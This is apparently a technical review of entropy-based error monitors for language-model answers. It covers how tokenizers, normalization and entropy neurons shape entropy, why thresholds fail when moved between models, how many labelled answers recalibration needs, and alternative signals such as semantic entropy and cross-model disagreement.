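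The tokenizer can also change which answers have the highest entropy. Suppose two models both give the year 1969 a probability of 50%, and 1968 and 1868 a probability of 25% each. The first model has a single token for each year, so the entropy is 1.04 whichever year it writes. The second model writes a year as two tokens, starting with the century. The entropy at the first token is 0.56. After "19" the model must choose between "69" and "68", which adds 0.64, but after "18" only "68" is possible. The total is 1.20 for 1969 and 1968, and 0.56 for 1868. If 1868 is wrong, the second model, unlike the first, has its lowest entropy on a wrong answer.

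The mean and the maximum also change, but the summed negative log-likelihood is the same in both models (0.69 for 1969 and 1.39 for 1868) because it depends only on the probability of the whole year. It is therefore safer for comparing model families. Dividing it by the number of characters instead of tokens adjusts for length without depending on the tokenizer.

If a tokenizer shortened every answer by the same proportion, a model's answers would keep the same order when ranked by mean negative log-likelihood. The order is more likely to change when answers mix ordinary words with numbers, code or several languages, because tokenizers differ most in how they split these.

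*SpeLLM* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2025) gives some idea of how much the output unit can matter. It converted four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models to predict ten characters in parallel instead of one token. The average entropy of the character predictions correlated with the original token entropy at 0.43 to 0.44 for the Gemma models, but only 0.07 to 0.08 for the Llama models. The low correlations can't be attributed to the change of unit alone, because the conversion also retrained part of each network and taught the model to spell just one of several likely tokens, which removes some of the original uncertainty.

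Tokenizers can't explain the gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, because the two models use the same one.

### Normalization, caps and temperature

At each position, the network produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. A final normalization step brings this list to a standard scale, and a table of weights called the unembedding matrix then converts it into one logit per vocabulary entry. In LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, the hidden state x becomes

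LN(x) = γ × (x − m) / s + β

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and γ and β are learned in training. Many newer models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. Doubling every number in the hidden state has practically no effect on the logits, because s doubles too. The overall size of the logits therefore depends largely on learned weights. If training makes those weights 1.5 times as large in one family, the effect is the same as dividing the temperature by 1.5.

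Changing the temperature moves the entropies of all distributions in the same direction but by different amounts, so it can reverse their order. Suppose that in one answer the decisive token has a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. In another answer, two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1 the entropies are 1.02 and 0.67, so the first answer looks more doubtful. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.0002 and 0.62, so the second does. If the first answer is right and the second is wrong, entropy ranks them correctly only at the lower temperature. When only two tokens have any probability, as in a yes-or-no question, applying the same temperature change to both answers can't reverse their order.

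Some models also cap their logits. Google's Gemma 2 replaces each final logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. This preserves the order of the tokens but shrinks the gaps between high logits. Logits of 30 and 20 become 22.8 and 17.5, which raises the second token's probability from 0.005% to about 0.5%. Logits of 10 and 0, which have the same gap, become 9.6 and 0, so the second token's probability hardly changes. A cap can therefore give different entropies to two distributions that would otherwise have the same entropy. Models are trained with the cap in place, though, so training may compensate for much of its effect.

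### How entropy neurons work

Some neurons in a model's last layer, called entropy neurons, mainly adjust the scale of the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the text so far, multiplies it by a fixed list of output weights, and adds the result to the hidden state. Most last-layer neurons raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. Entropy neurons have large output weights but very little direct effect on which token has the highest logit. This is possible because some directions in the hidden state barely affect any logit. About a dozen of the 768 independent directions in GPT-2 Small are like this, and the model's entropy neurons add their output almost entirely along them.

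This output still makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalization divides every component by a larger number. Suppose the part of the hidden state that determines the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The length rises from 3 to 5, so every logit shrinks to three fifths of its value. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 3, 1.8 and 0.6. The most likely token stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.87 to 0.72, and entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75.

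To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of web text and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalization scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

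All seven models examined have entropy neurons: GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The normalization scale accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may be one reason output entropy predicts correct answers better in some models than in others. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, trained with and without dropout on the hidden state but otherwise the same. The version with dropout had a clearer set of directions that have little effect on the logits. Such controlled tests are rare, but this one compared the unembedding matrices, so it doesn't show that dropout changes entropy or how well entropy separates wrong answers from right ones.

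### Whether entropy neurons help to identify errors

If an entropy neuron always had the same activation, it would act much like a fixed temperature. It would strengthen the link between entropy and correctness more directly if its activation were higher when the model was about to make a mistake.

In GPT-2 Small, the strongest entropy neuron slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and prevents very high losses on confident wrong ones. In one web text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, and they found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B. But any increase in temperature slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and lowers it on confident errors, so the pattern doesn't show that the neuron responds to errors in particular.

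Their experiment on repeated text suggests that the neuron could even weaken the link between entropy and correctness. They gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model predicted the copy much better than the original, and with lower entropy. When the researchers limited the strongest entropy neuron's activation to its average on the original, entropy in the copy fell by up to another 70%. The neuron therefore raises entropy in text that the model predicts well, which may improve calibration but also narrows the entropy gap between easy and difficult tokens.

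All of this evidence concerns next-token prediction in ordinary text, and Stolfo and colleagues leave question answering to future research. To test it directly, researchers could take saved answers by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, hold each model's entropy neurons at their average activation, recompute the entropies of the same answers, and compare the AUROCs before and after. Accuracy would stay the same because the answers wouldn't change. Repeating the test with random neurons would show whether any change in AUROC was specific to entropy neurons.

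### Later experiments on entropy neurons

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy neurons can also change what a model writes. The prompts state something false and then repeat the beginning of the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", give the answer it learned in training, or write something else. The researchers replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with their averages. Of the prompts that had produced neither answer, 2.5% then led to copying, compared with about 0.3% when the researchers did the same to random sets of neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the figure for entropy neurons was 6.2%.

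The models always chose the most likely token, so changing only the temperature would not have changed any answers. Entropy neurons must therefore slightly affect the ranking of tokens. The evidence is weaker for Mistral-7B, where their overall effect exceeded that of only 91% of the random sets.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, changed the architecture itself. They gradually replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2's normalization layers with a constant and trained the model briefly after each replacement. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, averaging the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, as the explanation by Stolfo and colleagues predicts. Average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original model. Expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The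 paper gives the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

This is good evidence that normalization affects calibration and the level of entropy. But the additional training also weakened the entropy neurons in a control model that kept its normalization, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed to the overconfidence. They don't report how well entropy ranks errors in either version.

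*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that base models and their post-trained versions have mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights, and concludes that these neurons can't explain differences in confidence between the versions. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since post-training could change how active a neuron is without changing its output weights.

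### Entropy profiles that cluster by family

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) measures entropy after every layer of the network. It applies the final unembedding step to each layer's hidden state, as if the model had to predict the next token at that point, and calculates the entropy of each prediction. This series of entropies is the model's entropy profile.

Researchers compared 12 GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters, using a blank prompt and averaging over the tokens each model generated. The profiles of entropy across layers clustered by family rather than size, and large and small members of a family looked much alike after the researchers rescaled the profiles to the same depth. In the GPT models, entropy starts high and falls gradually. In the Llama models, it starts low, rises and stays high through many of the middle layers, then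 falls at the end.

A blank prompt has no correct answer, so the clusters can't show that entropy predicts correctness better in one family than in another. Output entropy is only the last point of the profile, and two models with different profiles can end at the same value. A profile shared by a family also doesn't explain size inversions, where models in the same family differ in how entropy relates to correctness.

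The profiles also vary with the task. A simple classifier using only a model's profile could distinguish between continuing a story, counting words and identifying the main idea, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98. These AUROCs don't measure how well the profile predicts errors.

Ali and colleagues say they don't know which parts of architecture or training produce the family patterns. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, show that training data can make models with different architectures behave alike. They gave models 250 prompts and measured how much their 20 most likely next tokens overlapped, after subtracting the overlap expected for unrelated prompts. Pythia models had an overlap of 0.43 with each other and the same overlap with RWKV, which is recurrent rather than a transformer but was trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Models with no documented relationship had an overlap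 of 0.15. Overlap doesn't measure entropy, but these results make it risky to assume that models in a family behave alike because of their architecture.

### Families with high and low average entropy

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) compared average output entropy in four models on TruthfulQA. The models always chose the most likely token. The last column of the table approximates the total entropy by multiplying the mean entropy by the length.

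| Model | Mean entropy | Tokens generated | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.678 | 133 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.570 | 360 | 205 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.374 | 431 | 161 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.124 | 26 | 3 |

Gemma has the highest mean entropy per token, more than five times DeepSeek's, but Llama has the highest sum. The means are also hard to compare because the answers differ in length, and Cao and colleagues note that entropy per token tends to rise as a text gets longer. In the TruthfulQA answers, entropy rose over time for Gemma, stayed fairly stable for Qwen and fell for Llama and DeepSeek, so each mean depends partly on where the answer stopped. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so its low entropy is poor evidence of a difference in architecture.

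These mean entropies combine correct and wrong answers, so they are compatible with any AUROC. Tao and colleagues tested three of the same models on MMLU-Pro, where token-probability uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.514 for Gemma, 0.463 for Llama and 0.616 for Qwen. The models rank differently by AUROC than by mean entropy, but the two sets of questions also differ.

Whether a model family has high or low average entropy also varies between experiments. In Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiment on educational web pages, more than 65% of the Gemma 2 samples fell into the lowest of their entropy ranges, while the Llama 3 samples were spread more evenly. Gemma therefore had lower entropy than Llama, the opposite of the TruthfulQA result. The experiments used different model generations, sizes and texts, any of which could explain the reversal.

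### Compressed models and mixtures of experts

Tao and colleagues report that quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, typically changes their uncertainty results by no more than 5%. In their Qwen3 models, it hardly affects how token-probability uncertainty ranks errors. Calibration error changes more, and in both directions. Compressing to 4 bits raises it from 0.292 to 0.319 in the 14B model but lowers it from 0.149 to 0.135 in the 32B model. Quantization is therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps between model families, though it may require a new threshold.

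A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and uses only a few for each token. Tao and colleagues compare one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with Qwen3-32B, a dense model of similar total size and training. They suggest that mixtures of experts may estimate uncertainty better. Their main evidence is that scores based on hesitant wording separated wrong answers from correct ones better in the mixture-of-experts model.

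The results for token probabilities are mixed. In chat mode, the mixture of experts has a higher AUROC than the dense model (0.733 versus 0.688), but in thinking mode both have 0.791. The mixture of experts has the higher calibration error in both modes. Disagreement between repeated answers also ranks errors better in the dense model (AUROC 0.817 versus 0.789). If the architecture gave an advantage, it would probably appear more consistently. Mixtral 8x7B, another mixture of experts, had a lower AUROC than the dense Mistral 7B in tests by Plaut and colleagues.

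### Separating architecture from training

There is good evidence that tokenizers, normalization and entropy neurons affect entropy, and each could plausibly change how entropy ranks answers. It is still conjecture that any of them explains the differences in AUROC between model families. Comparing finished models can't settle the question, because families differ in both architecture and training.

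An inexpensive first test could compare base models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia, RWKV and Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organization and has a different tokenizer. Researchers could give models of similar size the same short factual questions and measure AUROC with summed negative log-likelihood and semantic entropy, which depend less on the tokenizer than token entropy does. A large gap between Pythia and RWKV would suggest that architecture matters, since both were trained on the same text. But their training settings also differ, and these older base models can't show how architecture interacts with modern post-training.

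A stronger experiment would be to train models of the same size, with the same tokenizer, in every combination of two architectures and two training recipes. If AUROC is 0.70 with the first recipe and 0.60 with the second in both architectures, the recipe explains the gap. If AUROC is 0.70 in one architecture and 0.60 in the other with both recipes, the architecture explains it. If each architecture does better with a different recipe, neither factor explains the gap alone. With 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers per model, the standard error of a difference between two AUROCs near 0.70 would be about 0.016, so a gap of 0.10 would be detectable. Each combination would also need several training runs with different random starting weights, because AUROC may vary between runs of the same design.

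## Using an entropy-based monitor on a different model

Developers replace their models often, and a monitor built for the old model may fail on the new one. They need to know how the two models differ and which parts of the monitor can still work, but they don't need to know whether architecture or training caused the difference.

### What a developer might keep

A developer could reuse the threshold on a different model, or a trained classifier that turns entropy statistics into a probability of error, or the choice of summary statistic, or only the procedure for building a monitor.

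| Kept from the old model | If the new model's entropy has a different scale | If its entropy–correctness link is weaker | If it shows a sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Wrong error rate until reset | More errors get through, and a reset may not help | Wrong answers pass and correct ones get flagged |
| Trained classifier | Wrong probabilities unless the inputs are rescaled | Overconfident estimates | Answers ranked in the wrong order |
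| Summary statistic | Still usable | Another statistic may do better | Usable only if turned around |
| Procedure | Works | Works, but may show that entropy isn't good enough | Works if the reversal holds for every kind of question |

Because of size inversions, a developer who validated a monitor on Qwen3-4B to save money could badly misjudge how well it would work on Qwen3-8B, even after retraining the classifier.

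Rescaling can make a classifier work on a new model if the new model's entropies differ only in scale. If every entropy doubles, so do the mean, maximum, quantiles and sum. Subtracting each statistic's average on the new model and dividing by its standard deviation then restores the original inputs without labelled answers. But if the new model has higher entropy because it makes more mistakes, rescaling removes useful information.

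Some classifiers can't be moved to another model. The classifiers in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) use one input for each attention head, a component that determines how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. Models can have different numbers of heads, and even where the numbers match, there is no reason to expect head 57 to do the same job in both. The paper trains a classifier for each of five Qwen3 and Llama models and tests it on new datasets, but not on other models.

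The choice of statistic is safer to keep when switching models. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's OlympiadBench results, the AUROC ranges from 0.80 to 0.90 across the nine models for summed entropy, and from 0.53 to 0.87 for mean entropy. Summed and maximum entropy are therefore reasonable first choices for mathematics and science. They still need testing, since both did poorly for Qwen3-8B on MATH and summed entropy was nearly useless on conversations.

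### How a 5% error rate can become 18%

Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions and gets 240 wrong. Its developer accepts only answers with an entropy below 0.2. Of the 600 accepted answers, 30 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Another 200 answers have entropies between 0.2 and 0.4, and 70 of them are wrong. The developer then applies the same threshold to model B. The table shows three ways B might differ from A.

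| Model | Accepted answers | Wrong answers among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| B, with every entropy half as high | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| B, with a weaker link | 600 | 108 | 18% |
| B, with lower accuracy | 450 | 60 | 13% |

Halving every entropy moves A's middle group below the threshold. The AUROC stays the same, and a new threshold of 0.1 brings the error rate back to 5%.

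If models A and B have the same accuracy and the same spread of entropies, but entropy predicts correct answers less well in B, then more of B's wrong answers have low entropy. A stricter entropy threshold helps only if errors are much rarer among the answers with the very lowest entropies.

In the last row, B gets 480 questions wrong instead of 240, but entropy separates its wrong answers from its correct ones just as well. As in A, 75% of correct answers and 12.5% of wrong ones fall below the threshold. The error rate among answers below the threshold rises because B gets more questions wrong overall. So an identical AUROC doesn't make a threshold safe to reuse.

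The developer could notice two of these problems without labelling any answers, because the share of accepted answers changes from 60% to 80% in one case and to 45% in the other. The weaker link between entropy and correctness produces the highest error rate, but the developer would not be able to detect it from usage logs because the share stays at 60%.

### Tests of moving a monitor between models

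*Entropy Sentinel* doesn't test whether a classifier trained on one model, such as Phi-3.5-mini, works on answers from another, such as Qwen3-8B. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a new classifier for every model, so their results show that the same procedure gives more reliable monitors for some models than for others. The closest evidence on transfer comes from related scores.

In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) fine-tuned several small models to decide whether an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation, and tested them at the same 28,058 points in dialogues. The threshold with the best F1 score was between 0.60 and 0.62 for models from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM2 families, but 0.24 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.13 for Gemma 3 270M. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold across six models, and using one model's threshold on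 another lowered F1 by up to 28 points.

With the same model, choosing a threshold on one set of dialogues and using it on another lowered scores by at most 0.4 points. The thresholds therefore transferred much better to new data than to new models. These scores come from classifiers trained for one task, so the losses for entropy could be larger or smaller.

*When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) uses entropy to decide when a model should reason at length. The best threshold was 32 for three models from the Llama and Qwen families, 39 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, and between 10 and 30 for models that tend to write long answers. A developer switching among the first three models could have kept the same threshold, but could not have known that in advance. The paper warns that its thresholds may not transfer to a new model, and it estimates a new threshold from a small sample of that model's output.

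*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on four language models lost only 0.4 F1 points on average when applied to a fifth. But the score it was applied to seems to come from a separate trigger that stays the same when the language model changes. If so, the score's scale also stays the same, and the result is weak evidence that an entropy threshold would work on a different model.

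The monitor also needs testing on a new version of the same model. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared how well simulated survey answers from three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama releases matched human data. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 got the sign right for 13 of 14 test pairs, but Llama 3.3 did so for only 10. The sample is tiny and the task isn't error detection, so this shows only that a later release can be worse at a task its predecessor did well. More direct evidence comes from the experiment by Ma, Wen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B so much more confident that a threshold set before the update would no longer have worked.

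### Which questions to label

Since neither thresholds nor classifiers can safely be reused on a different model, the developer needs labelled answers from the new model. The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of classifier. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained on every set of one to four benchmarks and measured the error in the estimated accuracies on the remaining benchmarks. The table gives the lowest and highest median error among the nine models.

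| Training benchmarks | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Most of the improvement comes with the second benchmark. By comparison, switching between a random forest, a logistic regression and a neural network changed the median error by at most 0.04.

More data doesn't help much if it is all of one kind. The best pair of benchmarks, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, had a median error of 0.087 across models, almost the same as the best set of four (0.086). The worst set of four was GPQA, LiveMathBench, MatSciBench and SciBench, which are all hard for these models. Its error was 0.191, worse than the 0.129 for OlympiadBench alone.

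A classifier trained only on hard questions has few examples of confident, correct answers to learn from, so its predictions can be badly wrong on an easy benchmark. Training only on easy questions provides too few examples of failures. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found the lowest errors when models got roughly 40% to 70% of the training questions right.

That range depends on the model. GSM8K and OlympiadBench worked well for models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, but a much stronger model may answer nearly every question in both correctly. The developer would then need harder questions to collect enough errors. The questions should also resemble real use, because a monitor that works on olympiad problems may fail on customer emails.

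### How many labelled answers a threshold needs

Choosing a useful threshold can take very little data. Plaut and colleagues had each model abstain when its highest answer probability was below a threshold, which they chose using 20 labelled questions. This worked almost as well as choosing the threshold using half of all their questions, but using only ten gave much worse results.

They scored a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −c. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, answering is worthwhile when

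p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 2, the model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Under this rule, abstention raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, but SOLAR 10.7B's only from 1.5 to 9.4. Both models answer about 67% of questions correctly, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities separate its errors from its correct answers much better.

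Twenty questions are enough to improve an average score, but they can't guarantee a low error rate. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set thresholds with the Clopper–Pearson limit, an upper bound on the true error rate given the number of errors in a sample. If none of n accepted answers is wrong, the limit at 95% confidence is

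1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 accepted answers, this limit is 14%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 accepted answers with no errors, 93 with one, or 153 with three. If the threshold accepts 60% of answers, the developer has to label about 100 to get 59 accepted ones. A good threshold can also fail the test by chance. One with a true error rate of 2% would have three or fewer errors among 153 accepted answers only about 63% of the time. If the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, some may pass by chance, so the developer needs to check the final choice on new labelled answers.

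Turning scores into probabilities takes more data than picking a cut-off, but not much more. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) fitted a logistic curve for each model on about 300 labelled questions and tested it on about 1,000. For most models and benchmarks, accepting only answers with a confidence above 90% then kept the error rate below 10%, and other cut-offs worked similarly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples restored most of a model's calibration after the kind of question changed. This was enough because the ranking of answers had stayed largely the same. Fifty examples would probably also be enough for a new model whose entropies are simply half those of the original model.

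These guarantees hold only while the questions and settings stay the same. When Salem and colleagues moderately changed the mix of question groups, the error rate under a single overall threshold exceeded the error budget for at least one group in 47% of trials. Using separate thresholds for groups of questions largely solved this for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

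Changing the prompt can have as much effect as changing the model. In one of the researchers' tests, a threshold set to allow 10% errors led to 20.3% after the prompt was changed to ask for reasoning. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt reduced this to 6.7%. Turning on thinking mode would also be a good reason to repeat the validation.

### Ranking, absolute error and the lowest entropies

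The developer should measure the monitor's ranking and absolute error separately, because they matter for different uses. AUROC measures how well the monitor picks out the most doubtful answers for review, and its standard error shows whether the sample is large enough to judge this. To test the monitor's accuracy estimates, the developer can leave out one kind of question, estimate the model's accuracy on it and compare the estimate with the graded result.

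The monitor for GPT-OSS-20B ranked benchmarks well but gave poor accuracy estimates. If the estimates are always too high by about the same amount, subtracting that amount fixes them. If the error changes with the subject, the developer can still use the ranking to decide which subjects to check first. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend using the ranking this way, followed by targeted evaluation before any high-stakes decision.

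The lowest-entropy answers need a separate check, because AUROC can be high even when many of them are wrong. The developer could grade 100 random answers from the lowest-entropy tenth of real traffic. If none is wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate for that group is 3%. With five errors, it is 10%. If the group's error rate is clearly above the target, a stricter entropy threshold is unlikely to help, and the developer needs another signal, such as a correctness probe.

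### Whether the new model returns token probabilities

All of this requires the new model to provide token probabilities. When Tao and colleagues tested 80 models in 2025, they could calculate token-probability uncertainty for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several Gemini and Grok models. They report no such score for Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, and note that DeepSeek's models did not provide valid probabilities.

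OpenAI's reasoning models may not support the same log-probability settings as its chat models, so a developer who switches from a chat model to a reasoning model could be unable to use the monitor. Access can change with any release, so it makes sense to send a test request in the intended mode before labelling anything. Developers who run open-weight models themselves don't have this problem.

### Hedging language

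Words such as "probably" and "might" also indicate uncertainty, and any language model can produce them. Tao and colleagues asked models to hedge when unsure, then had Llama 4 Maverick score how certain each response sounded. The AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across the models, compared with 0.46 to 0.81 for token probabilities. For Qwen3-8B in chat mode, the AUROC was 0.732 for the certainty scores and 0.572 for token probabilities.

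Hedging is a good fallback because its AUROC has a narrower range across models, but some of its high scores are misleading. Small models scored well partly because the judge rated badly formatted responses as uncertain, and the highest AUROC, 0.793, came from Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode. The lowest, 0.601, came from Phi-4-reasoning, one of the most accurate models in the study.

A threshold on hedging must also be reset for each model, since the calibration error of these scores ranges from 0.015 to 0.457. Scoring each answer requires a call to a second model. Tao and colleagues checked their judge only on short artificial sentences, such as one saying that a named person believes it is "highly likely" that their boss owns a blue car. The judge gave stronger expressions higher scores, but that doesn't show how well it would score a page of technical reasoning.

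### Differences between sampled answers

Comparing several answers to the same question avoids many differences in tokenizers and wording. In Althoubi's experiment, this method worked about equally well for every model family. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (Yeom, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly consistent pattern using 40 attempts at each of 7,500 MATH problems. For three sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Gemma 3 4B, the attempts contained more distinct answers when the model was wrong than when it was right. The paper doesn't report AUROCs for this comparison.

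The cost is high. Forty attempts at a problem from a 500-problem selection of MATH used about 24,000 to 37,000 tokens, depending on the model. To save tokens, Yeom and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the entropy of the 40 answers from the model's internal state at the end of the question. If the predicted entropy is H bits, the model makes about

1 + 39 × H / log₂ 40

attempts. That is one attempt at zero entropy, about eight at one bit and 40 at the maximum. Token use on these problems fell by 57% to 77%, with almost no change in accuracy.

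However, the probe reintroduces the transfer problem. It needs access to the model's internal state, and building its training data required 300,000 sampled solutions per model. Yeom and colleagues warn that its predictions may vary with model size and family.

### Programs that behave differently

Software can group code samples by what they do when run. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, sampled 12 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. They ran the programs on generated test inputs and counted two as equivalent if all their outputs matched. The table gives the correlation between uncertainty and the average share of hidden tests the programs passed. A useful uncertainty score has a strongly negative correlation.

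| Model | Predictive entropy, without grouping | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | −0.09 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.27 | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.11 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.43 | −0.68 |

The sign of the correlation depends on the model without grouping, but with grouping all seven correlations fall between −0.60 and −0.74. This is the clearest case of a different signal removing most of the variation between models. However, it compares whole problems, so part of the correlation comes from telling hard problems from easy ones. The method also requires good test inputs and running untrusted code.

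Semantic entropy still misses errors that a model repeats. Wei and colleagues looked at easy problems on which at least three of six programs were wrong. In 49% of these cases for Qwen3-8B, and 31% for GLM4-9B, at least five of the six programs behaved identically. When each model wrote three of the six programs, the figure fell to 6%.

One method pools the samples from two models. The pool's entropy equals the average semantic entropy of the two models plus a term for how much they disagree. If one model always writes a program with behaviour X and the other always writes one with behaviour Y, each model has zero entropy, but the pool has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. If both models always make the same mistake, the pool's entropy is zero.

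Wei and colleagues then limited the share of failing problems that the system may accept. At a limit of 5%, Qwen3-8B alone accepted 40% of the problems it solved, while the pair accepted 72%. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the pair can also return a program written by GLM4-9B. Pairing helped less when both models came from the same family, and it made almost no difference to the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B.

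The single-model results also suggest a risk floor. For GPT-OSS-20B, the share of solved problems accepted almost exactly doubles, from 40.5% at a 5% risk limit to 80.8% at a 10% limit. Interpolation would produce this doubling if the zero-entropy group alone exceeded the 10% limit, in which case no real threshold could meet either limit.

### A second model's reaction to the answer

Using a second model takes less compute if it reads the first model's answer instead of writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) calculates two scores from one pass of the second model over the answer. One measures how unlikely the answer's tokens are under the second model's probabilities, and the other is that model's average entropy at the same positions.

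Suppose the first model names Sydney as Australia's capital with 99% probability, and the second gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 5% and some other city 5%. The second model's surprise at "Sydney" is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, which is high. Its entropy is only about 0.39, because most of its probability is on Canberra. Surprise is therefore better at catching confident errors, while the paper finds entropy most informative when the answer should come from retrieved documents.

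This method works even if the first model is closed and returns only text. The second model can stay the same when the first is replaced, which keeps the scale of the scores more stable. The threshold still needs checking, because a new first model may make more errors, or errors that the second model shares. The paper's main results are averages over many pairs of models, and a particular pair could do much worse.

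### The shape of the entropy curve

For models that reason at length, the way uncertainty changes during a response may transfer between models better than its level does. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes each response by features such as the slope of its uncertainty and how closely it follows a straight line. If every value doubles, the slope doubles, but the curve remains just as straight. A measure of straightness can therefore stay usable after a change of scale that would make a threshold on the mean unreliable.

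These features predicted correctness in every type of model tested, and their AUROC was up to 59% higher than that of Self-Certainty, a score based on how far each token distribution is from uniform. They were already informative early in a response, so a system could stop a failing attempt before generating the rest. They add almost no computation, but they require token probabilities and a classifier trained on labelled answers. Because they worked across models, the same features are worth trying on a new model, with a classifier fitted to that model's own answers.
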